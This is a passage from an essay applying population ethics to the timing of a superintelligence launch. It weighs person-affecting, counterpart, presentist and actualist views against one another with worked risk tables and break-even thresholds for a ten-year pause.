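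Another critic objected that the argument treats Amy and Bobby as if they already existed. Before we choose, the critic said, our only options are to create one person at 1, one person at 100 or two people at 10. Thornley answered by describing the options in terms of two particular pairs of sperm and egg. We could combine the first pair, the second or both, and the same three problems arise even though no one is named.

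### Choosing among several AI timetables

The exact pattern in Thornley's case is unlikely to arise among AI timetables. In that case, Amy exists only under options 1 and 3, and Bobby only under options 2 and 3. Any two timetables share the children conceived before they diverge, and almost none conceived much later. Suppose that a third timetable diverges from the first in year five and from the second in year ten. The first two must then diverge from each other in year five, so anyone who exists under both the first and the third also exists under the second. Nobody is in Amy's position, except perhaps a child from a frozen embryo.

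However, an option that nobody should choose can still change the verdict. Take the two plans for a pause again, and apply the rule of least harm to particular individuals. If the only options are launching now and a pause with the seniority plan, the pause is right. It is better for people alive today, and the children born during it have no better alternative. Adding the equal plan produces these losses, in billions of expected years:

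| Option | Loss to people alive today | Loss to children born during the pause | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 492 | none | 492 |
| Pause, equal plan | 569 | none | 569 |
| Pause, seniority plan | none | 780 | 780 |

Launching now has become the right choice. The equal plan gives the children a complaint against the seniority plan, but it is too costly for living people to be chosen itself. So a proposal to treat the children better leads the rule to recommend a policy under which they never exist. (The table treats everyone alive today as equally likely to die during the pause, but the ranking is the same if we separate those who would die from those who would survive.)

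A forum critic's two-step method, based on work by the economist Partha Dasgupta, gives the same verdict. The first step rules out any option that is worse overall than another with exactly the same people, which eliminates the seniority plan. The second step chooses the remaining option that is best for the people who exist in all of them. That option is to launch now.

This makes it easy to manipulate which policy such views favor. An official who wanted an early launch could propose a generous pause that nobody would adopt, and so rule out a less generous pause that people would otherwise have chosen. The official would not have to change any estimate of the AI's danger.

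The critic who defended Morgenbesser's choice suggested that people with narrow views should often act as if they held a wide one. If they are indifferent between Amy at 1 and Bobby at 100, they should choose Bobby, in case something like option 3 becomes available later. For AI, this would mean that when two timetables are equally good for living people, governments should prefer the one that is better for whoever comes later. But this only breaks ties, and any pause long enough to make AI much safer would lead to the deaths of some living people who would otherwise have survived.

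## Children born during a ten-year pause

By the end of a ten-year pause, the world would contain 1.3 billion children who do not exist today. On narrow views, nearly all of them carry no weight, because an immediate launch would lead parents to have different children. Wide views can count them as more than a tie-breaker, but differ on whether they are a reason to pause or to launch now.

An exchange on LessWrong helps to explain why. One commenter had assumed that people who care only about the eight billion now alive would also care about anyone born over the next 20 years. The commenter then realised that this is just caring about future people, since there is no real difference between future people who will have been born by some date and future people in general. A reply disagreed, on the grounds that causing someone not to be born seems different from waiting until they are born and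 then killing them. Suppose that someone today sets in motion events that are certain to wipe out humanity in 2035. According to the reply, people's intuitions might count any of three groups as the victims:

- people alive in 2025 who are still living ten years later
- everyone living at that point, including children born in the meantime
- all of these people and the descendants they would have had

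The person who replied guessed that few people would choose the smallest group. They also distinguished "future-present" people, who will be alive when the disaster happens, from "future-future" people, who would have come later.

In the shared example, a failed launch after the pause would kill 8.88 billion people, including 1.3 billion future-present children, who are born during the pause. Concern for these children can make pausing look worse, because they would be born just before a dangerous launch. Pausing looks better to those concerned about future-future people if it makes humanity more likely to survive and have descendants.

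### When the children would exist

With the large gain, which cuts the extinction risk from 30% to 15%, there are three possibilities:

| How dangerous the AI is | Probability | Children born in the next ten years if we launch now | Children born in the next ten years if we pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadly now and after the pause | 15% | none | 1.3 billion, who die at the launch |
| Deadly now, safe after the pause | 15% | none | 1.3 billion, who get long lives |
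| Safe now and after the pause | 70% | 1.3 billion, who get long lives | 1.3 billion, who get long lives |

If the AI is safe at both dates, the two policies produce different children but the same number of them. This assumes that people would have children at the same rate after a successful launch as during a pause.

### Matching possible children with one another

Meacham's rule compares each child with a counterpart who would exist under the other policy. He calls the pairing a saturating counterpart relation because it matches as many people as possible. As in Clare's case, it matches living people with themselves, and the others one to one in whatever way keeps the harm lowest. Anyone without a counterpart in some outcome counts as having zero welfare there.

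Suppose one option creates one person with a welfare of 10, and another creates two people with welfares of 10 and 5. If we matched the person at 5 with the person at 10 in the first option, the larger population would contain 5 units of harm. To keep harm as low as possible, we instead match the two people at 10 with each other, which leaves the person at 5 without a counterpart. That person's welfare is above zero, so neither option does any harm and both are permissible.

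Meacham assumes that we know what each option will lead to, so we have to extend his rule before applying it to AI. The simplest extension is to work out the harm in each row of the table and multiply it by that row's probability.

If the AI is deadly now, launching immediately means that no children are born later who could be counterparts to those born during a pause. Some of the children born during the pause would die young, but their lives would still be worth living, so the pause does not harm them. If they would live long lives, that does not count in the pause's favor. If the AI is safe at both dates, every child has a counterpart with an equally long life. The children therefore make almost no difference to the comparison, and the choice depends on the people already alive. Launching now has a 15% chance of depriving 7.58 billion of them of a long life, an expected loss of 1.14 billion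 long lives. Pausing has a 70% chance of depriving 0.62 billion of a long life, an expected loss of 0.43 billion. Pausing is better, and the break-even risk is 24.3%, the same as for the presentist.

Harney (2023), in *The Interpersonal Comparative View of Welfare*, argues that counterpart views lack an advantage of Parfit's kind of wide view, which can take every future person's welfare into account. For example, in the case where only an immediate launch would be deadly, a pause would give 1.3 billion children long and happy lives, but counterpart views give their welfare no weight because there is nobody to compare them with. Harney also objects that these views cannot distinguish harming a particular person from creating someone who is worse off than another person would have been. Many people find the first much worse, which is part of why person-affecting views attract them.

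Matching children with counterparts prevents an official from manipulating the decision by proposing a generous pause that nobody would adopt. Launching now is then better than a pause with the seniority plan, whether or not anyone proposes the generous pause. The children who would get 600 years under the plan have counterparts who would get 1,400 after a successful launch now.

But an unused option can still distort the verdict in other cases. Thomas takes one from Jacob Ross, in which Adam already exists and Eve does not:

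| Option | Adam | Eve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | does not exist |
| 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | −200 | 100 |

The rule requires option 1 because it leaves Adam only 10 units below his best, while option 2 leaves Eve 80 units below the welfare she could have had in option 3. Yet option 2 seems clearly best, since it is better for Adam and gives Eve a good life. *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm* (Campbell and Kaczmarek 2026) lists this tendency to avoid creating good lives that could have been better as one of two challenges for theories based on avoiding harm.

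#### Harm measured by expected welfare

Meacham mentions that uncertainty can also be handled by measuring harm by a person's expected well-being. This changes the result if never existing counts as zero well-being. Each possible child then has an 85% chance of a long life with a pause and a 70% chance with an immediate launch. Launching now lowers each child's chance by 15 percentage points, an expected loss of 0.195 billion long lives in total.

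Thomas warns that this method risks turning into the total view. In his example, one act gives both Adam and Eve a welfare of 10. A second act gives Adam 15, but Eve will exist only if a tossed coin lands on its edge, in which case she will also have 15. Under the method, Eve's loss from the second act is almost 10, more than Adam's gain of 5, so the act is impermissible. But if the second act gave Eve no chance of existing, it would be permissible even if Adam gained nothing. Thomas finds it hard to believe that a tiny chance of existing could make such a difference.

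### Comparing averages instead of pairs

Thomas suggests considering every matching that pairs as many people as possible, while still pairing anyone who exists in both outcomes with themselves. He would treat all of these matchings as equally likely to be correct rather than choose the most favourable one. This leads to a comparison of numbers and averages.

In the example above, the single person has a welfare of 10 and the two people have an average of 7.5. The single person is compared with one "statistical" person at 7.5, so the larger population is 2.5 units worse. Meacham's rule instead matches the single person with the person at 10 in the larger population, so there is no difference.

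For a risky choice, Thomas uses expected numbers of people. The calculation for the children born over the next ten years goes like this:

| | Launch now | Pause, large gain |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of children | 0.91 billion | 1.3 billion |
| Expected number who get long lives | 0.91 billion | 1.105 billion |
| Average share of a long life | 1 | 0.85 |

Launching now leads to more children only if it succeeds, so all of them get long lives. A pause leads to 1.3 billion children whatever happens later, and an expected 15% of them die at the launch. The formula compares 0.91 billion children at the pause's lower average with 0.91 billion at the higher average from launching now. The difference of about 0.14 billion long lives counts against pausing. The other 0.39 billion children born during the pause are surplus, and their good lives add nothing. Including everyone born more than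 ten years from now raises the loss slightly, to at most 0.16 billion.

So two counterpart views that agree about Clare disagree about the pause, because only one of them keeps the possible states of the world separate. A choice that Thomas describes shows why it is hard to say which view is right. One act creates Eve with a welfare of 1 if a coin lands heads, and nobody otherwise. The other creates her with a welfare of 10 if the coin lands tails, and nobody otherwise. Choosing the first act seems gratuitous, and his wide views forbid it. But anyone who knew how the coin would land, whichever way that was, would be permitted to choose it, and it is hard to explain why not knowing should make it wrong.

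Thomas argues that we should ignore the separate states because the alternative depends on how we label people who do not yet exist. We could call a couple's possible children "the child conceived in March" and "the child conceived in May", or "the elder" and "the younger". If we are unsure which description fits which child, relabelling can turn a choice without risk into a risky one. He calls this move "admittedly suspicious", but thinks anyone who rejects it has to explain what is wrong with it.

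### A benefit from existing or a loss from dying

Parfit's creation-benefit principle does not need any matching, because it counts a good life as a benefit to the person who lives it. Children who exist only because of the pause therefore count in favor of pausing. If the AI is deadly now and safe later, 1.3 billion children get long lives that an immediate launch would have prevented. This case has a 15% probability, so it adds 0.195 billion expected long lives to the pause's total. If the AI is safe at both dates, the same number of children benefit either way. If it is deadly at both dates, the pause gives the children an average of about five years of life, a tiny benefit compared with 1,400 years.

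Someone who cares only about future-present people might count the children in the opposite way. A good life would add nothing when it begins, but once a child exists, dying in a failed launch would count as the loss of a long life. The children who survive would then add nothing to the value of the pause, while the 15% chance that 1.3 billion children die would count as an expected loss of 0.195 billion long lives.

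These calculations give the following break-even risks. As before, r is the extinction risk after the pause, and the numbers in the conditions are in billions of people:

| How the children count | Effect on the pause, large gain | Pausing is better if | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched within each possible state | almost none | 7.58(1 − r) > 5.74 | 24.3% |
| Existing is a benefit | +0.195 billion | 8.88(1 − r) > 6.65 | 25.1% |
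| Compared by averages | −0.14 billion | 8.49(1 − r) > 6.65 | 21.7% |
| Only deaths count | −0.195 billion | 7.58(1 − r) − 1.3r > 5.74 | 20.7% |

All four approaches favor pausing for the large gain and launching now if a pause would bring only the small one. They differ only when the pause would leave a risk of between about 21% and 25%. Most of the people affected are already alive, so even opposite ways of counting the children change the threshold by only a few percentage points.

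Counting only deaths is the hardest of these approaches to defend. The children who die would not have lived longer if we had launched now, because they would never have existed. If the AI is deadly at both dates, neither policy in the example could have given them a long life, but the pause gave them a few good years.

The approach also implies, implausibly, that nobody should have children, because every child will die one day and the approach counts deaths against creating people but gives good lives no weight. In another LessWrong discussion, about whether to start a family despite the danger from AI, a commenter pointed out that about half of all children in the past died before they were 15. The commenter argued that if a 50% chance of early death were a good enough reason not to have children, no one should have had any until industrial times.

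A defender could answer that the approach is meant to count only people we kill, not everyone who dies. That is more plausible, but it changes what the objection is about. The wrong would then be launching a dangerous AI when the children are alive, and people could pause without doing that.

### Why the children alone cannot justify the small gain

With the small gain, the pause leaves an extinction risk of 27%, so there is only a 3% chance that the AI is deadly now and safe later. For people alive today, pausing yields 0.21 billion fewer expected long lives than launching now. If existing is a benefit, the children add 0.03 × 1.3, or about 0.04 billion, which is less than a fifth of the difference.

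About 7 billion later people would have to benefit from existing to reverse the verdict, since 0.21 divided by 0.03 is roughly 7. At 130 million births a year, that is everyone born in the next 53 years, including the children born during the pause. Someone who thinks creating a long life is a tenth as important as giving one to a living person would need to count about 70 billion later people.

Parfit's principle has no natural cut-off at ten or 53 years. If humanity survives, it could easily have many more than 7 billion descendants, all of whom would benefit from existing. The break-even risk is 29.6% with 100 billion later people and 29.96% with a trillion. With numbers that large, almost any reduction in risk justifies the pause, as on the total view. Parfit's principle allows for other considerations, but Harney points out that if we simply add up everyone's welfare, this kind of wide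 view also leads to the Repugnant Conclusion.

The result for the small gain also depends on the birth rate. Suppose a successful launch permanently lowered the birth rate by 18%, perhaps because people with centuries ahead of them wanted fewer children. A pause would then add about 0.24 billion births over the ten years, even if the AI was safe all along. On a view that treats existing as a benefit, these births would be just enough to cancel the advantage of launching now. If a launch raised the birth rate instead, the extra births would count in favour of launching.

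Thomas proposes a middle position between giving these extra lives full weight and giving them none. On the *hard* version of his wide view, extra good lives never justify a cost to other people. On the *soft* version, they can cancel a reason against an option but cannot create a reason for it. With the small gain and at least 7 billion later people, the hard version still requires an immediate launch. The soft version permits either choice, and neither version would require the pause, however many happy descendants there were.

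He finds the same pattern in a simplified choice about human extinction. Present people can make some sacrifice to remove a small risk that humanity will die out and lose a future containing 10²⁰ people. If their only other option is to do nothing, the hard version forbids the sacrifice, and the soft version permits either choice. The soft version therefore appeals to people who admire sacrifices for future generations but do not think anyone has to make them. It is less helpful to a government deciding whether to pause.

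### If the pause causes the catastrophe

In the example so far, pausing never makes things worse, but Bostrom lists several ways it could. Computer hardware and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively when it ends. The world would also be exposed for longer to other dangers that more advanced AI could have reduced. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes postponing superintelligence for what could be decades, also acknowledges that its plan would create some paths to authoritarian rule, though fewer than the current course.

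Suppose there is a probability c that launching the AI now would be safe but a ten-year pause would end in catastrophe. With the large gain, the total risk after the pause is then 15% + c. In this case, the 1.3 billion children born during the pause die young, whereas with an immediate launch, 1.3 billion other children would have lived long lives.

These children now matter to Meacham's rule even when we apply it separately to each state. Each of them has a counterpart who would have lived for 1,400 years, so the pause harms them greatly. If c is 5%, their expected loss is 0.05 × 1.3, or 0.065 billion long lives. The table shows how large c can be before launching now becomes better:

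| How the children count | Highest added risk worth accepting |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 9.3 percentage points |
| Matched within each possible state | 7.9 |
| Existing is a benefit | 10.1 |
| Compared by averages | 6.7 |
| Only deaths count | 5.7 |

Under the rule that matches children within each state, unlike the other rules here, the answer depends on more than the total risk. If the pause leaves a 15% risk, it also matters whether an immediate launch would have failed in the same circumstances. In the original example it always would have, so the children made no difference. If the two dangers were completely independent, there would be a 10.5% chance that only the pause ended in catastrophe, and the children would count against the pause by 0.14 billion long lives, the same as when we compare averages. Applying this rule therefore requires estimating how far the danger now and the danger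 later have the same causes, which may be even harder than estimating the total risk.

Bostrom also worries that a pause could become a permanent ban. Such a ban would have similar effects without killing anyone. If an immediate launch would have succeeded, children born under the ban would live perhaps 80 years each, while their counterparts would have lived 1,400.

### Creating people one choice at a time

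Besides his argument against narrow views, Thornley has one against wide views. Suppose we can create either Amy, with a welfare of 1, or Bobby, with a welfare of 100. On most wide views, it would be wrong to create Amy. In a case called Two-Shot Non-Identity, we first decide whether to create Amy and later, perhaps decades later, decide whether to create Bobby. We know from the start that we will face both choices.

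Suppose we create Amy and later decline to create Bobby. The result is the same as choosing Amy over Bobby in the single choice. If a wide view permits us to decline, what we may do depends on something that seems morally irrelevant, such as whether we pull one lever or two. If it forbids us to decline, we have to create Bobby once Amy exists, though we would have been free not to if we had never created Amy. Whether we have to create a happy person would then depend on what we did decades earlier.

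Meacham's rule permits the sequence if we apply it again at each choice. By the time we decide about Bobby, Amy is alive, so we match her with herself, and she is no worse off without him. Thomas objects, for a related reason, that this way of matching people is inconsistent over time.

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that if we know both choices in advance, we should judge all the plans together. We could create nobody, Amy, Bobby or both. The critic ruled out only creating Amy alone, because creating Bobby alone would also add one person, but with a better life. If the second choice comes as a surprise, the critic thought that ending up with only Amy was just bad luck. For example, a man might believe that his only remaining sperm sample will produce a child who is blind in one eye. He has the child, and then the laboratory finds a healthy sample it thought it had lost.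 The critic saw nothing wrong with the man being content with one child.

The example of the man is convincing, but it does not settle the original case, in which we know what is coming. Thornley replied to that case with a variation. Suppose we first declined to create a child with a welfare of 101, and decades later we could create Bobby with a welfare of 100. By the critic's reasoning, we now seem forbidden to create him, because we could have had a slightly happier child instead. It is strange that an opportunity we turned down long ago could make it wrong to create someone with a wonderful life.

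A defender of wide views could object to the person's plan instead of their last step. Someone who intends from the start to create only Amy acts on a worse plan than they needed to. Someone who turns down the first child and later sincerely changes their mind about having children does not act on a bad plan. This avoids the strangest result, but it implies that two people could make the same choices with the same effects and only one of them would have done wrong, because of what they had intended.

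Similar choices could arise after a successful AI launch. Suppose people can settle a distant group of planets immediately, with 80 billion settlers at a welfare of 40, or wait a century and settle them with 80 billion different people at a welfare of 90. If there is room for only one settlement, they should wait, according to a wide view. If there is room for both and they have already founded the early one, they must create another 80 billion people, according to a view that takes the whole sequence into account. Under the same view, if they had never founded the early settlement, they could leave the planets empty.

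## A pause reconsidered by the people alive ten years later

The group that presentists count changes during a ten-year pause. In the shared example, 0.62 billion of the people alive today have died by the time it ends. The 1.3 billion children born during the pause, who did not count when it began, now count as much as anyone. Governments could end or extend the pause at any point, so today's plan will last only if later people still want it.

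### Whether the wait ever ends

A LessWrong commenter on Bostrom's post worried that presentists would never launch. Suppose people alive today have 40 years left on average, and it is best for them to launch in three years. A year later, the people then alive also have 40 years left on average. If it is again best for them to launch in three years, and this repeats every year, the launch never happens.

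The objection fails in Bostrom's basic timing model because the AI becomes safer during the wait. People who redo the calculation a year later start from a lower risk, and in the timing formula this shortens the remaining wait by exactly one year. In the worked case, with a 50% initial risk and 5% yearly progress, the plan unfolds like this:

| Years already waited | Risk of launching now | Best remaining wait |
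|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 8.8 years |
| 3 | 43% | 5.8 years |
| 6 | 37% | 2.8 years |
| 8.8 | 32% | none |

The threshold for launching stays at 32% as long as death rates and the pace of safety research do not change, so the commenter's assumption that the living always have 40 years left helps keep the plan stable. If the risk never fell, a three-year wait would not be best in the first place.

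### Older survivors in a young population

The model is this stable partly because nobody in it ages. At a constant death rate, someone who has waited ten years can still expect to live another 40. In reality, the people who agreed to a pause would be older when it ended and would probably have fewer years left.

As a rough calculation, if the 8.2 billion people alive today would each live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, they have 328 billion years of life left in total. They would live about 79 billion of those years during a ten-year pause, leaving the 7.58 billion survivors with about 33 years each. Children born during the pause would have around 70 years each, which raises the average for everyone alive to about 38. Births therefore keep the population almost as young as it was, while today's people want an earlier launch as they age.

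The timing formula gives these results for the worked case:

| Average years left without superintelligence | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5.1 years | 39% |
| 40 | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 50 | 12.0 years | 27% |

The survivors, with 33 years left, would launch once the risk fell to about 36%. The whole population, with 38 years left, would wait almost two years longer, until the risk was 33%. The gap would be wider if ordinary medicine improved. If the average time people had left rose from 40 to 50 years during the wait, they would reach the planned date after 8.8 years and then postpone the launch by another three years.

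The same thing can happen in the shared example, which uses real death rates. Suppose the first pause cuts the risk from 30% to 15%, and a second ten-year pause would cut it to 7%. Suppose also that 0.7 billion people would die during the second pause, all of them people who are alive today. The expected numbers of long lives, in billions, are:

| | Launch after ten years | Launch after twenty years |
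|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 6.44 | 6.40 |
| Children born during the first pause | 1.11 | 1.21 |
| Everyone alive after ten years | 7.55 | 7.61 |

A presentist today should plan to launch the AI after a ten-year pause. Ten years later, a presentist should extend the pause, even though the AI is exactly as dangerous as everyone expected. This is because the children born during the pause now count, and they gain from a safer launch while hardly any of them will die waiting for it.

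This reversal happens only if the second pause leaves a risk in the narrow range between about 6.4% and 7.7%. It also happens only once here. After twenty years the risk is 7%, and about 8% of the people then alive would die during a third decade of waiting, so that decade would not be worth it for them even if it removed all the remaining risk.

Necessitarians face the same reversal, because after ten years the children exist whatever anyone chooses.

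In *Future-biased government*, Gonzalez, Lazkano and Smulders (2015) find a similar problem in government saving. They model a series of governments that each maximise the welfare of the generations then alive. In the simplest version, people live for two periods and care only about themselves. This period's government gives no weight to people born next period, so it would like its successor to save nothing. But the successor represents those people and saves for their old age. Waiting for safer AI resembles saving, because it mostly burdens the old and benefits the young. In their model, the conflict persists even if parents care about all their descendants, because the young still care too little about the old.

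### Successive groups with their own reasons to wait

In a footnote, Bostrom considers endless delay. One possible cause is that people often give far more weight to immediate downsides than to distant ones. Someone may resolve to go swimming and then balk at the cold water. People might likewise agree to a launch date, think "not today" when it arrives, and set a new one.

He adds that the same thing could happen even if nobody is inconsistent in this way. The people in charge might always be neither very old nor very sick, and so prefer to wait for decades. By then, others would have replaced them and would have their own reasons for delay.

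Suppose that 35-year-olds always decide when to launch, thinking only of themselves. Their annual risk of dying starts at 0.2% and doubles every eight years. With the risk and rate of progress from the worked case, the best launch date for the first group is about 20 years away, when they will be 55. But the 35-year-olds in charge at that point would rather wait another 13 years, and the group after them another eight. The launch eventually comes after about 59 years, when the launch risk is 2.4% and any survivors of the first group are 94.

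Changing decision-makers can therefore nearly triple the delay without making it endless, because each group inherits a safer AI than the last. An endless delay would need a further cause, such as the swimmer's reluctance, or ordinary medicine cutting death rates to the level expected after a launch. With death rates that low, people in the basic model would have nothing to gain from a launch that carried any risk. In the discussion of his paper, Bostrom agreed that if people were safe both individually and collectively, a person-affecting view would favour much slower and more cautious development. But he argues in the paper that even if nobody died any more, a launch could eventually be worthwhile, provided that it made life much better, people discounted the future and safety kept improving.

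He thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement. He is more concerned about a single dominant developer, or an international body with wide discretion over the launch date. Competition instead risks a launch that comes too early, since every group that wants to wait has to keep all the others from launching, and nobody can undo a launch.

### Binding later people, counting them early or letting them decide

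People alive today could try to bind their successors by fixing the launch date in a law or treaty. Gonzalez and his co-authors describe a law that might last, in which a government commits its successors to permanent transfers from the young to the old. The transfers slow growth, but later governments have no reason to repeal the law because they cannot recover the investment that earlier governments failed to make.

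A fixed launch date would not have this protection. In the shared example, the people alive after ten years would gain by repealing it. Today's people could secure the launch indirectly by cutting the safety research planned for the second decade, since later people would launch on schedule if a second pause would leave the risk above 7.7%. Making waiting less useful just so that nobody chooses it would be perverse. A fixed date would also prevent developers from responding to safety tests, and it would expose 1.3 billion children to a 15% risk when the people alive at the time would choose a 7% risk.

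Another response is to count foreseeable children from the start. If presentists gave the 1.3 billion children full weight today, they would plan a twenty-year pause, and the people alive in ten years would agree. But if they gave each child less than about 43% of a living person's weight today and raised it to full weight in ten years, the reversal would still occur.

Calvo and Obstfeld (1985), in *Optimal Time-Consistent Fiscal Policy with Uncertain Lifetimes*, reach a similar conclusion about a planner who cares about both living and unborn people. If the planner discounts living people's future welfare back to the present, but unborn people's back to their dates of birth, the planner will have a reason to change the plan for the unborn once they exist. Discounting everyone's welfare back to birth, including that of people already alive, solves this problem. A presentist cannot treat people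 equally in this way without giving up presentism, which counts only people alive now. And if children born in the next ten years count, it is hard to see why those born in the ten years after that should not.

Presentists could instead accept the reversal. There is a reason for it, since the second decision affects people who did not exist at the time of the first. Similarly, a couple can sensibly choose a small flat before they have children and a larger one afterwards. But couples who expect children usually take them into account when choosing the first flat, whereas presentists give no weight to people who do not yet exist.

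Accepting the reversal can also make today's people act more rashly, because they expect later people to be more cautious than they would like. *A New Class of Problems in the Calculus of Variations* (2015) treats such planning as a game between successive generations, in which today's planner has to settle for the best policy that later planners will follow. Suppose a first ten-year pause would cut the risk from 30% to 24%, and a second would cut it to 17%. For people alive today, launching now gives 5.74 billion expected long lives, a ten-year pause gives 5.76 billion and a twenty-year pause gives 5.71 billion. They would prefer to pause for ten years. But the people alive at the end of that pause would extend it to twenty, so today's people do better to launch immediately, at a 30% risk. The differences are under 1%, and small changes to the numbers would remove the problem.

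### If earlier generations had reasoned this way

Habryka objects that earlier generations of presentists would have gambled humanity away. This is the opposite danger, that successive groups take too many risks. A calculation shows why he might be right. Suppose people with 30 years left on average can try a technology that has a 1% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years. If it fails, it either kills everyone or changes nothing. If they only want to maximize their expected years of life, they should try it at any extinction risk below about 46%. If every generation accepted a gamble with that much risk until one succeeded or humanity died out, humanity would die out about 98% of the time.

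The main reply is that the choice may arise only once. No earlier generation had a technology with a real chance of ending ageing, and Greenblatt expects few similar gambles after superintelligence. Reconsidering a pause does not add gambles either, because people take the risk of the launch only once, however many times they postpone it.

People with 1,400 years ahead of them would also have more to lose, since a 1% risk of extinction would reduce each person's life expectancy by 14 years. But this makes them cautious only if they aren't offered a larger gain. A 1% chance of living for a million years gives 10,000 expected years, so people who judge options by expected years should accept it even if the other 99% is extinction.

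Discounting the future rules out most of these gambles. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the first generation should accept an extinction risk of only about 1.1% for its 1% chance of success, and a million-year life is worth hardly more than a 1,400-year one. Habryka's objection is therefore mostly a problem for presentists who add up years without discounting them.

But discounting does not fully answer this. Presentists in an earlier century would have given no weight to the fact that nobody alive today would exist if their gamble failed. That seems a serious omission to us, and presentists deciding about AI now would leave out later generations in the same way.

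## A launch that ends in extinction, judged by those who actually exist

Actualists can partly repair this omission, because they count everyone who actually exists, now or in the future. If humanity has descendants, actualists give them the same weight as people alive today. But a launch that kills everyone leaves no descendants, so actualists judge it by counting only the people alive at the time.

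### The restriction to actual people

The philosopher W. V. Quine adopted the restriction in a short discussion of population growth, quoted in *The Need for Merely Possible People* (Gustafsson 2024). He wanted a principle that would let us limit the population but still require us to protect the environment for later generations. He proposed respecting the interests of people not yet born, but only those who will actually be born. *Axiological actualism* (Parsons 2002) turns this idea into a rule for ranking outcomes only by how good they are for actual people. *An actualist explanation of the procreation asymmetry* (Cohen 2020) uses the idea to explain why we may decline to create happy children but may not create miserable ones.

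Arrhenius points out that actualists, unlike necessitarians, count a child whom a couple could have chosen not to have, as long as the couple does have the child.

Many people think extinction is bad largely because of the generations who will never live. Jeff McMahan, who considers extinction the worst practically possible outcome, supports this view with an example from Jonathan Glover in which everyone takes a pill that makes their lives as good as possible but leaves them infertile. McMahan argues that if taking the pill makes things worse, it must be because of the people who could have had good lives and now never will.

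Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, replies that this argument has a gap. She agrees that merely possible people matter for their own sake, and even that a happy life benefits the person who lives it. But McMahan also needs the premise that a loss counts against an outcome even if the person who suffers it never exists in that outcome. Roberts prefers to count a loss only against outcomes in which that person exists. On her view, parents should do well by the children they have but were not obliged to have them. The case against a launch that killed everyone would, on her view, rest entirely on the people who died.

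Actualists reach the same conclusion about extinction as Roberts, but she is not an actualist. Her rule applies in the same way to every outcome, whether or not it is the actual one. Actualists single out the actual outcome, so their verdict on a launch can depend on whether the launch happens.

### Launching when a pause gains little

In the version of the shared example where a ten-year pause cuts the extinction risk only from 30% to 27%, launching now gives people alive today 5.74 billion expected long lives, and pausing gives them 5.53 billion. An actualist also counts anyone else who will exist, which depends on what we choose and whether the launch succeeds.

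The table includes children born in the next ten years, who number 1.3 billion under either policy if humanity survives. Never existing counts as zero years of life, and each choice is judged by the odds at the time. The last two columns give expected long lives, in billions, for the people who count.

| What happens | Who counts | Launch now | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| We launch and everyone dies | people alive today | 5.74 | 5.53 |
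| We launch and it succeeds | people alive today and children born after the launch | 6.65 | 5.53 |
| We pause | people alive today and children born during the pause | 5.74 | 6.48 |

If the launch kills everyone, only people alive today count, and launching gave them better odds. If the launch succeeds, the children born afterwards exist only because of it, and their 70% chance of a long life adds 0.91 billion to the total for launching. If we pause, different children are born, and their 73% chance of a long life adds 0.95 billion to the total for pausing. Including later generations would widen the gap in the second row, and in the third if humanity survives.

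Whichever choice we make, launching or pausing, is therefore the right one. This is especially troubling for launching, because it prevents the people who would have made pausing right from ever existing. A government that wanted to launch would not have to answer to them, and it could truthfully say that it had done the best it could for everyone who ever existed.

The third row assumes that a new life adds to the total. If existing cannot be a benefit, the children born during the pause do not count in favor of pausing. Living people still lose 0.21 billion long lives by pausing, so launching is then right whether we launch or pause, as it is for a presentist.

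Spencer, in *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission*, rejects Broome's argument that existing cannot be better for anyone than never existing. An actual person can prefer a world in which they never exist, even though they would have no preferences in that world. Similarly, Spencer argues, the actual world can be better for someone than a world without them, even though this comparison would not have been true if they had never existed. Campbell and Kaczmarek (2025), in *The Parent Trap*, suggest avoiding the dispute by adding up the well-being of actual people in each outcome. Someone who does not exist in an outcome adds nothing to its sum, and nobody has to say that existing was better for them.

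#### The limit set by people alive today

Actualists always count the deaths of living people. With the large gain, where the pause cuts the risk to 15%, the expected number of long lives among living people is 6.44 billion from pausing and 5.74 billion from launching. If the government launches anyway and everyone dies, actualists condemn the decision because it was a bad gamble for everyone who actually exists.

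But if the same launch succeeds, the children born after it raise its total by 0.91 billion, to 6.65 billion. That is more than the 6.44 billion from pausing, so the launch was right. Two governments could take the same gamble on the same evidence, and only the lucky one would have acted rightly. Actualists can avoid this result by denying that new lives add to the total, in which case launching with the large gain is wrong whether or not it succeeds.

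An unlucky launch also looks better when judged by the odds than it does in hindsight. Suppose we launch when the pause would have brought only the small gain, and everyone dies. The pause would have had a one in ten chance of making the AI safe, and would have given most people up to ten more years in any case. So the launch turned out badly for the people who count, even though the odds favoured it. Roberts separates these two judgements with the example of a parent whose gamble will very probably improve a child's life greatly but might ruin it. If the gamble fails, the result is worse than if the parent had done nothing, but taking it may still have been permissible.

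### Whether the right choice can depend on what we do

Philosophers call a theory's verdicts *normatively variant* if what we ought to do depends on what we in fact do. Broome finds this so implausible that he thinks it casts severe doubt on actualism. Krister Bykvist, whom Spencer quotes, adds that such a theory is a poor guide to action, because you can't find out whether you ought to do something until you know whether you will do it, and by then deliberating is pointless. Hare and Brian Hedden have also argued against theories on which what you ought to do sometimes depends on what you believe you will do.

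Actualists have some reasonable replies. Spencer imagines someone who can adopt either child A or child B, and would improve B's life slightly more. If parents may favour their own child, adopting A is permissible if the person adopts A, but would not have been if they had adopted B. Howard-Snyder, in *Damned If You Do; Damned If You Don't!* (2008), offers five counterexamples to the principle that an act's moral status never depends on whether someone performs it. Gustafsson says in *Is Objective Act Consequentialism Satisfiable* that this dependence need not be very worrying as long as we can always act in a way that satisfies the theory.

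Spencer also answers the worry about deliberation by saying that we can work out in advance which options would be permissible if chosen, and then pick one of them, as a donkey between two equal bales of hay must do to avoid starving. This is fine for small choices. But with the small gain, both launching and pausing would be permissible if chosen, so an actualist government would have to decide whether to risk extinction without further moral guidance.

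#### Permissions that disappear when used

Spencer accepts that an option can be *attractively permissible*, meaning permissible if we choose it but not if we choose something else. But he thinks no option can be *elusively permissible*, meaning permissible only as long as we do not choose it.

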